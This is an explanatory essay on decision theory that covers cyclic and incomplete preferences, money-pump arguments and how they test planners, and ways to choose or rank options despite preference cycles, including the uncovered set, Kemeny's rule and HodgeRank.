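# Planners for Agents with Inconsistent Preferences: How They Work and How They Can Still Be Exploited

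## Cyclic preferences, incomplete preferences and planners

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. It usually assumes that the agent can rank its options from best to worst. Such an agent plans by finding the highest-ranked outcome it can reach and the steps that lead there. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers the course of action with the higher average, weighted by probability.

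Some agents have no complete, consistent ranking of their options. Their preferences may be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or incomplete, with some pairs of options unranked. A person can develop such preferences through ordinary ways of comparing things, and a group can have them even if every member is consistent. A planner is a procedure that turns preferences and a description of the available choices into a course of action. With cyclic or incomplete preferences, it has no best option to aim for. It may also be vulnerable to a money pump, a sequence of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

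### Strict preference, indifference and gaps

*Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory, defines preferences using a single relation, that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but does not like Y at least as much as X. If it likes each at least as much as the other, it is indifferent. If it likes neither at least as much as the other, it has a preferential gap between them. Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps. They are transitive when an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, always likes X at least as much as Z. A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its first option. It needs at least three options, because the definition of strict preference rules out preferring both X to Y and Y to X.

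Preference gaps are easy to confuse with indifference. In Gustafsson's example, an agent has a gap between an apple and an orange because it cannot weigh their qualities against each other. An indifferent agent would behave much the same, taking either. But if the apple becomes slightly worse, say by being bruised, the indifferent agent now prefers the orange, while the agent with a gap still has no preference. Gustafsson more or less stipulates this difference, because otherwise the distinction would not affect what anyone does.

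For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers it has never added before. A pair that the agent has not yet compared is therefore not necessarily a gap in its preferences. By contrast, *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (Cseh and Juhos, 2018), a study of how to match two groups of people by their preferences, uses a single relation for both incomparable pairs and pairs whose relation is not yet known. It gives the example of a sponsor choosing between two players who have never played each other, as opposed to two who played a draw.

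An incomplete ordering is roughly a ranking with some comparisons missing. If the preferences it does contain form no cycle, one can fill in the missing comparisons to get a full ranking that reverses none of those preferences. A cyclic ordering may include every comparison, but they conflict, so any full ranking has to reverse at least one. An agent's preferences can be incomplete, cyclic or both.

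### Where cycles come from

Gustafsson's coffee drinker can take one lump of sugar (A), two (B) or three (C). She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. So she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A. If she cared only about taste, she would be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but would still prefer C to A. Those preferences would be intransitive but not cyclic. Her actual preferences form a cycle because she also prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same to her.

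The same pattern can arise in hiring. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer cares most about intelligence, but treats IQ scores within about three points of each other as equal because the tests are unreliable, and chooses between equals by experience. The employer therefore prefers a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to a second with 117 and three years, the second to a third with 120 and none, and the third to the first. Cycles can also be much longer. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so each extra crossing looks like an improvement, yet everyone prefers the untouched lawn to the one left after a large number of crossings.

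Counting criteria can also produce cyclic preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe many real preferences even approximately, because people who judge by numerous criteria will form cycles. In his experiment, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe it, 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners.

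| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

In May's experiment, A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Of the 62 students, 17 had cyclic preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Careless answers would produce cycles in both directions about equally often, and the chance of all 17 agreeing would then be 1 in 65,536. May's explanation, that these students chose whichever option was better on more criteria, therefore seems right. However, the experiment was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and the other 45 students ranked the options consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

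A stricter rule, such as preferring an option only if it wins on nearly every criterion, does not prevent cycles if there are enough options. Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which each option beats the next on 99 criteria and the last beats the first on 99. Even the cautious rule "prefer an option that is better in some respect and no worse in any" can produce a cycle when the agent doesn't notice small differences. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher George Schumm, in which three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a blue and a green ball. For each colour, the agent can tell only one pair of boxes apart. If the agent prefers the first box to the third for its red ball, the second to the first for its blue ball, and the third to the second for its green ball, these preferences form a cycle, even though the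 agent never traded one colour off against another.

Majority votes among people can produce cyclic preferences, just as majority votes among criteria can. Suppose three raters rank three options, one as A, B, C, one as B, C, A and one as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study it in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* because developers train language models on pooled comparisons of this kind. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. No reward model can match the majority in this example, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward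 model matches the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

How often cycles occur depends on the assumptions made about the raters. With three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible splits of opinion give a cycle. If at least three raters each draw a ranking independently at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more likely to rank high than others, within fixed bounds. Real raters work from shared instructions and may agree much more than these random rankings would.

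If an agent always prefers one of any two options to the other, then any longer cycle in its preferences contains a cycle of three. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it instead prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. An example with three options therefore loses little generality.

### A cycle with margins

Suppose an agent prefers A to B with margin 3, B to C with margin 1, and C to A with margin 2, where a margin is a number for how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. Votes are one way to get such numbers. If four of twelve raters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by nine votes to three, B beats C by seven to five, and C beats A by eight to four. Each margin is the number of votes the winner gets above six, which is half the total.

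The margins in a preference cycle cannot be differences in value. If an agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 1, and C to A by 2, then treating the first two margins as differences in value would make A worth 4 more than C, but the agent prefers C to A by 2.

The example needs one more option, A-minus, which is A minus a small payment. The agent prefers A to A-minus and A-minus to B. Gustafsson argues that such an option should exist because anyone who strictly prefers A to B prefers it by some amount, and so would make some payment, perhaps a tiny one, to have A instead. The agent also prefers C to A-minus. This does not strictly follow from preferring C to A, but it would be odd to prefer C to A and yet prefer a worse version of A to C.

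The description of an option has to include any payment the agent makes to get it. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* explains why. If A, B and C already include everything the agent cares about, then cycling from A back to A does the agent no harm, however many times it happens. The agent is harmed only if it loses something along the way, such as money, and then it ends up at A-minus, which is A with less money, rather than back at A.

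### What a planner takes in and gives out

A planner takes a decision tree and the agent's preferences over prospects, and it returns a plan or a policy. A decision tree is a diagram of every choice and chance event the agent may face, in order. By convention, squares mark choices, circles mark chance events, and the branches end in outcomes. A prospect is what a plan leads to, either an outcome or a probability distribution over outcomes. A plan specifies a choice at every choice point the agent could reach while following it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

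The tree and the preferences are separate inputs, and conflating them causes much confusion. Suppose an agent at A likes C best and B least, and can reach C only through B. It should go to B. The LessWrong post uses this case to argue against the common inference that an agent that prefers A to B will never move from A to B. An agent that moved only to things it liked better would stay at A forever. So an agent that prefers C to A will not necessarily trade A for C whenever someone offers, because its choice depends on what comes afterwards.

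In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a reward function records what is desirable, a separate transition function records which states actions lead to, and planning with both produces the policy. But a reward function assigns a single number to each state, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. The post raises the possibility that the real problem with cyclic preferences is that they give planning no definite goal.

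### Why choosing the best option fails

The obvious rule for a planner is to choose an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Gustafsson calls this the Maximization Rule. It works for any pair of options from the example, but when A, B and C are all available it permits none of them, because the agent prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. Adding A-minus does not help, since the agent prefers A to it. Similarly, if a tree contains one plan that ends in A, one that ends in B and one that ends in C, a planner that compares them all by this rule cannot recommend any of them.

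Even if the preferences have gaps, the rule always returns at least one option when the options are finite in number and the preferences contain no cycle. An agent that starts with any option and keeps moving to one it prefers can never come back to an option it has left, because that would be a cycle. It must therefore eventually reach an option to which it prefers no other, and the rule returns that option. With the apple and the orange, the rule returns both, so the planner has too many answers rather than none.

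Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe decision makers with cyclic choices as paralysed once they face more than two options. Cseh and Juhos give a matching example in which three men all want to marry one woman, whose preferences among them form a cycle. Whichever man she marries, she prefers another who would have her, so no match is stable. Cseh and Juhos prove that if nobody's preferences contain a cycle, a match stable in this sense always exists and a fast procedure finds one. If one side may have cyclic preferences, even deciding whether such a match exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on large cases.

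Comparing the options one pair at a time and discarding each loser gives an answer, but whoever sets the order controls which option wins. If the agent compares A with C first, C wins but then loses to B, so the agent ends up with B. If it compares B with C first, it ends up with A.

Rabinowicz is not convinced that agents with cyclic preferences cannot choose at all. On his reading, a preference for C over A means that C would be the one worth choosing if those two were the only options. It does not strictly follow that A is unworthy of choice when B is also available. He calls a cycle benign if a rational choice from the whole set exists and vicious if none does, and he notes that many people regard the options in a Condorcet cycle as equally worthy. His objection seems fair, but the planner still needs a rule, because pairwise preferences alone do not settle which options are worth choosing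 from a larger set. Several rules give an answer when preferences are cyclic, but their answers differ.

### Four planners and what to want from them

Planners also differ in how they treat the agent's own later choices:

- A myopic planner treats each choice as if it were the last.
- A naive planner picks an attractive plan at each step without asking whether it will later follow it.
- A backward-induction planner predicts its last choices first and works back, treating its own later choices as facts.
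- A committed planner picks a plan at the start and carries it out even where it would now prefer to deviate; philosophers call this resolute choice.

The empty answer is a bigger problem for some planners than for others. If every choice in the tree is a yes or a no, and chance plays no part, the myopic and backward-induction planners only ever compare two things at a time, and the cyclic preferences rank each pair. Naive and committed planners compare all the available plans together, so they need a rule for larger sets before they can make their first choice.

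The first requirement for a robust planner is that it not be exploitable. The agent's preferences and the planning rule should never together lead the agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. This demands less than never missing a benefit. Passing up a sure improvement is a forgone gain, which is a less serious failure than being exploited, and Gustafsson points out that some endless series of offers force a forgone gain even on agents with faultless preferences.

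A planner that refuses every trade never loses money, but it also leaves the agent holding B when someone offers A for free. So the planner should still act on the preferences it received. Replacing the cycle with a ranking would also stop the money pump, but Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to adopt different preferences to be safe, the original ones still look irrational. To answer him, a planner has to keep the cycle. It cannot satisfy all three preferences when all three options are available, because whichever one it chooses, the agent prefers another. Acting on the preferences therefore has to mean something weaker than satisfying all of them, and how much weaker depends on the planner.

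## How a money pump tests a planner

The earliest money pump is about university jobs. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes it from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000 (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. His head of department charges him $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A, then realises that Mr S. prefers C to A and offers to move him back to C.

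In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who offers a professor three contracts and charges $20 a swap. The professor values one step up in rank at $500, but two steps at less than $1,000. After three swaps, he has his original contract and $60 less. The name "money pump" came ten years after the original story. Gustafsson doubts that its authors meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept. They may have meant only that Mr S. would regret choosing any of the three jobs.

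### The standard pump

The standard version needs only one payment. The agent starts with A, and an exploiter makes it up to three offers. If the agent refuses an offer, the dealings end and it keeps what it has.

| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Preference behind accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C over A |
| 2 | C | B | B over C |
| 3 | B | A-minus | A-minus over B |

A myopic planner accepts all three offers because each one looks like an improvement on what the agent holds. The agent ends up with A-minus, though it could have kept A by refusing the first offer. The exploiter gets C and B back, so it finishes with everything it began with plus the payment. If small payments leave the agent's cycle of preferences unchanged, the exploiter can start again from A-minus.

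A naive planner can fail here too, even though it considers whole plans. Suppose its rule for choosing among several options allows B. It plans to accept two offers and then stop, which would leave the agent with B. But when the third offer comes, A is no longer available, and the planner compares only B and A-minus. The agent prefers A-minus, so the planner abandons its plan and pays for the third trade.

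### What makes the test fair

Rabinowicz points out that even a fully rational agent can be exploited by someone who knows more, so a convincing test has to show the agent doing badly in the light of its own information. The agent must therefore know the whole decision tree before its first choice, including what follows each refusal. Gustafsson attributes a slightly different condition to the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which is that the exploiter must behave as the agent expects, whatever else the exploiter knows. This condition is more useful for testing a planner because it is easy to check that the planner goes through the same tree it was given.

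The story of Mr S. does not meet this condition, since he seems to learn of each offer only when it arrives. If he knew all the offers in advance, he could see where the trades lead and stop in time. This was long the usual reply to money pumps, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) that other pumps catch planners with foresight.

The agent's preferences must also stay fixed during the test. Someone who prefers A to B in the morning and B to A in the evening might pay to swap in both directions, but the loss would come from a change of mind, not from cyclic preferences. The agent must also be able to refuse every offer, because a forced loss is not evidence about its preferences. Gustafsson builds this requirement into his main principle, which compares two plans available at the start. Under the first, the agent refuses every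 offer and ends up with some prospect. Under the second, it ends up with a worse version of the same prospect. An agent that prefers the better version and knows the decision tree should not follow the second plan.

An agent could escape every money pump by never paying for anything, so Gustafsson assumes that an agent that strictly prefers one option to another is always willing to make some small payment to get it. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, not necessarily money, since an agent that does not mind losing money is no worse off for paying it.

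The assumption is less plausible for an agent that cares only about things that come in whole units. If it prefers A to B by exactly one cent, paying one cent for A leaves it indifferent between the two, and the exploiter can't charge any less. Gustafsson replies that the exploiter can replace A-minus with a gamble that usually gives A and occasionally gives A-minus. The agent then pays only some of the time, but the exploiter still risks nothing.

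### Pumps that force a loss and pumps that permit one

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational, but at some step refusing would also be rational. The standard pump is forcing for a myopic planner with cyclic preferences, because the planner strictly prefers to accept each offer.

Preferential gaps give rise to non-forcing pumps. Suppose an agent has a sound apple and cannot rank an apple against an orange, whether or not the apple is bruised. An exploiter offers to trade it an orange for the sound apple, then a bruised apple for the orange. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and end up with a bruised apple when it could have kept a sound one. But it may also stop after the first trade and keep the orange. Gustafsson considers such pumps implausible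 as ways of making money, because the exploiter may only have swapped an orange for an apple.

A tester has to check every choice that the planning rule allows, because a single run can miss a fault. For example, a planner that tosses a fair coin when its preferences don't rank two options would accept both trades in a two-trade money pump only a quarter of the time, so one run would probably not reveal the problem.

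The test also depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose the agent starts with A and ends up with C minus a small payment, in a tree where it could have had C for nothing. If it prefers even the reduced C to A, it is better off than when it started, and the exploiter had to give up C to get the payment. The agent has missed part of a possible gain, but it has not paid for something it already had. Gustafsson considers the objection that the exploiter's profit is irrelevant to whether the agent is rational, and that taking the worse version of something when the better one was available is bad enough. He replies that this stricter standard would condemn even agents with faultless preferences in some endless series of offers.

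### Endless series of offers

Suppose an exploiter offers an agent a dollar, then another, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any time and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay an extra dollar. The agent's preferences are consistent, since it prefers more money to less. Yet at each step taking another dollar looks better than stopping, and if the agent never stops, it ends up a dollar poorer. If its preferences were to blame for this loss, money pumps would prove too much, because they would also count against an expected-utility maximiser.

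Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would predict at the first offer that it will accept all the later ones. Accepting the first dollar would then lead to a loss of one dollar, and refusing it would lead to no loss. So the agent should refuse, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer. He extends the argument to show that rationality cannot even permit accepting every offer. This extension also assumes that an agent should not choose an option if some rationally permitted result of it is worse than every permitted result of the alternative.

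It is harder to say what the agent should do instead. It cannot simply end such dealings at the first opportunity every time, because an exploiter could begin by offering to go away for fifty cents. Gustafsson suggests, only as a sketch, that the agent should refuse this offer and then also refuse the first dollar. Any plan to stop at a particular sum would be arbitrary, and the agent would see just as much reason to go on when it reached that sum. If it can randomise, it might instead refuse each offer with a small fixed probability. It would then be certain to stop eventually, provided that it accepted the result and did not randomise again.

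Whatever the agent does, it forgoes a sure gain, because it could always have taken one more dollar. A test that failed agents for forgoing sure gains would therefore fail every agent in this case, which is a good reason to fail agents only for being exploited.

The reply works only for an agent that looks ahead. A myopic planner with the same faultless preferences accepts every dollar and loses, so the planner alone can be at fault when an agent is exploited in an endless series of offers. The series must be endless because even a myopic planner would refuse a known last offer if accepting it meant handing the money back. Real offers run out, so someone testing a planner for practical use can probably set these cases aside.

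### Relabelling the outcomes

An agent might avoid being exploited by the standard pump if it describes its options more finely. It prefers A-minus to B, but perhaps it prefers B to "A-minus when it could have had A". It then turns down the third offer and keeps B, and its preferences look consistent. But any agent can use this defence, whatever it chooses. Levy reports the philosopher John Broome's conclusion that if finer descriptions can explain away every apparent cycle, the ban on cycles is empty because nobody could break it.

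Some finer descriptions of outcomes are clearly legitimate. In an example of Broome's, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but staying at home when it is cowardly is a different outcome from staying at home when it isn't, and he may reasonably care about the difference.

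Gustafsson therefore proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Maurice can rationally care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home count as different. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped. By the third offer, the agent can no longer get A, so its earlier chance to keep A is a sunk cost and should not affect its choice between B and A-minus. A-minus therefore counts as the same outcome whether or not the agent has been money pumped, and the agent should still accept the trade.

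The coffee drinker poses a technical problem for this rule. If she cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, rationality arguably requires her to be indifferent within each pair. Under the rule, one lump would then be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, although one and three plainly differ. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the cups apart indirectly. One lump tastes different from three but two lumps do not, which is a noticeable difference between one lump and two.

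A more serious weakness is that applying the rule requires first deciding what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no such limits on preferences. The line between rational and irrational concerns is also hard to draw. He discusses the economist Mark Machina's case of a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin, and once it has landed she wants to abide by the result. Gustafsson allows this because a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly. An agent that minds having been overcharged could be defended similarly. To treat the cases differently, he relies on the claim that sunk costs are irrelevant, which the philosopher Robert Nozick, for one, disputed.

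His argument also assumes that a choice should depend only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this because agents do better in some decision problems if they take account of branches they can no longer reach. It also objects that an exploiter has to describe outcomes as the agent does. Someone who keeps paying to travel between the same cities may look like a victim of cyclic preferences, but they may want the journey itself. This second objection seems right, but it applies only when outcomes are badly described, and Gustafsson's outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about.

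A tester can avoid much of this dispute by deciding before the first offer how to describe each outcome, for instance by the option the agent ends up with and the money it has left. The result then applies only to agents that care about nothing else. If the agent also cares about how it got there, the tester has to include that from the start rather than add it afterwards to excuse a loss.

### An argument about rationality and an engineering check

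Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational in principle, however unlikely anyone is to meet an exploiter. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not be a matter of luck. He does not claim that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects, or that consistent ones are useful.

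The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. In a passage that Levy quotes, Lewis remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can always refuse to do business with them. He thought the guaranteed loss matters because it shows that the agent holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not because the agent is in danger of being exploited.

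If exploitation is only a symptom, it should be possible to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences without an exploiter. Levy discusses Gustafsson's 2013 attempt to do so, in which Mr S. has to choose one of the three jobs and, whichever he chooses, prefers another. Levy objects, much as Rabinowicz does, that pairwise preferences do not settle a choice among all three. Mr S. could pick at random, or judge the three jobs together in some other way, and be content with the result. This is a fair objection to the version without an exploiter, but it does not help a planner in the standard pump, which offers the options two at a time.

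An engineer can use the same trees to check whether a planner is safe to deploy. For that purpose, it matters a great deal how likely the planner is to meet a pump and how much it is likely to lose. Some pumps work only if the exploiter knows the agent's exact preferences and controls every offer. These are less worrying for a planner that works among indifferent strangers than for one that bargains with people who study its behaviour.

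The two uses also require different things of a planner. To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, one has to find a decision tree in which no rational way of planning avoids a loss. An engineer needs only one planner that avoids losses in the trees it will face, and may not care whether its way of planning counts as rational.

### Whether exploitability proves irrationality

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences can be exploited even when the agent has foresight, but he denies that this alone makes them irrational. An attitude can be judged by whether the agent has good grounds for it, as well as by its consequences. If someone has good grounds for cyclic preferences because they compare options on several criteria, the risk of losing money may not be enough to make those preferences irrational.

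He supports this with a case about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her into doubting a certain claim, so that she gives it a probability of only 1/2. She believes that the claim would still deserve a probability of 3/4 if that happened. A bookmaker can make money from her in three steps:

- She pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if the brainwashing happens.
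- She pays 15 for a ticket worth 20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing does not happen.
- If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 10, which now seems fair to her.

Each deal is fair by her own probabilities at the time. If there is no brainwashing, she loses 1 on the bet and gets her refund. If there is, she gains 4 on the bet and loses 5 on the ticket. Either way, she loses 1 overall. Rabinowicz shows that she can lose even if she foresees all the deals, provided the bookmaker adds a small reward to each one and she knows the bookmaker will make the last offer whatever she does earlier. Yet it seems reasonable for her not to trust her future opinion.

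Rabinowicz concedes that one can resist the comparison, because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences expects to keep the same preferences. So he also describes a married couple who share their property but trade separately. The wife ranks three items in the order Y, X, Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. She trades X for Y, he trades Y for Z, and she trades Z for X, with a small payment each time. Neither has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice, yet together they end up poorer. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's decisions at different times can be related in much the same way, so that each decision can be rational even if they don't fit together, though it is desirable that they do.

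The analogy is imperfect because neither spouse's preferences contain the whole cycle, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences always has all of it. But it suggests that the loss depends partly on how separate decisions fit together, which a planner can change without changing the preferences.

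## Ranking options, or choosing among them, when preferences form a cycle

A planner that compares whole plans has no best option to choose when its preferences among A, B and C form a cycle. Before planning starts, it can either keep the cycle and narrow the options to a set from which it may choose any member, or replace the preferences with a ranking that departs from them as little as possible.

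### Narrowing the options to a set

The top cycle is the smallest set of options such that the agent prefers every option inside it to every option outside it. If the agent prefers one option to all the others, the top cycle contains only that option. If there is no such option, and the agent prefers one option to the other in every pair, the top cycle contains at least three options.

Liu and colleagues prove that, again assuming no ties, one can sort any collection of options in this way by finding the top cycle, setting it aside, finding the top cycle of what remains, and so on. Each group is either a single option or a cycle, and the agent prefers everything in an earlier group to everything in a later one, so the groups form a ranking and any conflict stays inside a group. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but between 51% and 53% of raters prefer a fourth response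 to each of them, so a planner looking for the best response can ignore the cycle.

The top cycle works less well in the running example. With only A, B and C available, it contains all three. Adding A-minus creates a longer cycle, because the agent prefers A to A-minus, A-minus to B, B to C, and C to A. The top cycle then contains all four options, so a planner that uses it may choose A-minus when A is available for free. That seems disqualifying, since the agent loses money in a single choice. The top cycle can also fail to rule anything out when there are many options. Liu and colleagues note that in some random models, a single cycle almost certainly runs through all the options when there are enough of them.

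The uncovered set is stricter. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything B beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers.

| Option | What it beats | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A-minus, B | nothing |
| A-minus | B | A |
| B | C | nothing |
| C | A, A-minus | nothing |

A covers A-minus because it beats both A-minus and B, the only option that A-minus beats. C beats A but does not cover it, because A beats B and C does not. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and C. If there are finitely many options and no ties, the uncovered set contains at least one option. A covering option beats the covered option and everything that option beats, so it has more wins. Nothing can therefore cover the option with the most wins.

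Gustafsson calls this the Uncovered-Choice Rule in *Money-Pump Arguments* and uses it to replace the Maximization Rule, which permits no option when the preferences form a cycle. The new rule prevents the agent from picking A-minus in a single choice where A is available, but it does not stop the standard money pump.

### How a naive planner still loses

A naive planner reapplies the rule at each offer to the outcomes it can still reach. The results below are for the standard pump, in which the agent starts with A and the exploiter offers C, then B, then A-minus.

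| Offer | Outcomes still within reach | Uncovered set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A-minus, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A-minus, B, C | A-minus, B, C |
| 3 | A-minus, B | A-minus |

The rule permits B at the first offer, so the planner can aim for B and end up paying for A-minus, as in the previous section. Only A covered A-minus. Once the planner has traded A away, the rule permits a plan at the second offer that ends in paying, and it requires the payment at the third.

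The planner may also refuse one of the first two offers, so this pump does not guarantee the loss. If the planner picks uniformly at random from the uncovered set at every offer, it accepts each of the first two offers two-thirds of the time and ends up paying four times in nine.

A fixed tie-breaking rule only changes where the exploiter has to start. A planner that always picks A when the choice rule allows it will refuse the first offer in the standard pump. But suppose the agent starts with C and the exploiter offers B, then A, then C less a small payment. The planner accepts the first two offers to reach A. Its remaining options are then A and C less the payment, and the agent still prefers the latter, so it pays. This happens because the uncovered set depends on which options are available, and every trade removes one.

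### Deleting the weakest preferences

The most direct repair deletes preferences until no cycle is left, choosing them so that their margins add up to as little as possible. In the example, the agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 1 and C to A by 2. Deleting B over C breaks the cycle at a cost of 1, and the remaining preferences give the ranking C, A, B. With only three options, one can check every ranking:

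| Ranking | Preferences it overrules | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 |
| A, B, C | C over A | 2 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 4 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 5 |

In voting theory this is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgements. In computer science it is the minimum feedback arc set problem, where each preference is an arrow between two options and the task is to remove arrows of the least total weight so that no loop remains. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) prove in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that the two problems are equivalent. The twelve raters from the first section make 36 pairwise judgements in total. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking C, A, B, which contradicts 14 of them. The next best ranking, A, B,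 C, contradicts 16.

This repair doesn't change consistent preferences, because without a cycle it has nothing to delete. It also puts an option first whenever the agent prefers that option to every other, even if there is a cycle among the others.

Its drawback is that it can require a lot of computation. Three options have six possible rankings, ten have more than three and a half million, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Some methods are faster than checking every ranking, but the problem is NP-hard, like the matching problem in the first section, and Jiang and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even with four voters. The amount of computation doesn't matter for a planner choosing among ten options, but it probably does for one that ranks thousands of possible plans.

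### Splitting the margins into a consistent and a cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues propose a repair that needs less computation, now called HodgeRank because it uses Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the margins as closely as possible, measured by the sum of squared errors.

If the agent has compared every pair and all the comparisons count equally, an option's score is the sum of its margins, counting defeats as negative, divided by the number of options. A scores (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3, B scores (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, and C scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so A and C tie, with B below them. With complete rankings from voters, this gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place on a ballot.

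The scores account for part of each margin, and what remains is the cyclic part:

| Preference | Margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C over A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The consistent part adds up to zero around any loop because it is made of differences between scores. The cyclic part has the same size and direction at every step. The squared values of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared margins, so we can calculate each part's share of the preferences. Here the consistent part accounts for 2/14, or about 14%, and the cyclic part accounts for the rest.

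If an agent paid the margin for each swap, going once around the loop would cost it 6, all of which comes from the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about currencies, treating the logarithms of exchange rates as margins. If the margins around a loop do not add up to zero, a trader can make money by exchanging currencies around it. They found no cyclic part beyond rounding error in their data on seven currencies.

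The method can find a cyclic part even when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 1, and A to C by only 1. It ranks the options consistently, but its margin for A over C is not the sum of the other two, so the method finds a cyclic part of 1 in each comparison.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to check the ranking. They argue that when the cyclic part is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle. By this standard, the scores in the example are not very informative, since the cyclic part of each comparison is 2 and no two scores differ by more than 1.

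They also tried the method on six films, using ratings from Netflix customers. The cyclic part made up 30% of the total when a margin recorded only how often one film got the higher rating, and 77% when it recorded the average difference in stars. For a third kind of margin they report 115%, which must be a mistake or a different measure, because a least-squares fit can't leave a residual larger than the original total. The method was more useful for identifying which comparisons were unreliable. Two of the films, *Witness* and *October Sky*, appeared in loops whose cyclic part was about four times the difference between their scores, and their order changed with the type of margin. Comparisons between other films looked more reliable.

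Least squares is also fast. Doubling the number of options multiplies the computation by about eight. The method still works if some comparisons are missing, because it fills in each one with the difference between the two options' scores. That makes sense if the agent has not yet compared the options. But if the agent has compared them and has a preferential gap, the repair attributes to it a preference or an indifference that it doesn't have.

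Squaring the errors affects the result too. Jiang and colleagues consider minimising the plain sum of the errors instead, which gives less influence to extreme margins. In the example, this doesn't determine which option ranks first, because the smallest possible sum is 6 and any of the three options can be on top in a ranking that achieves it.

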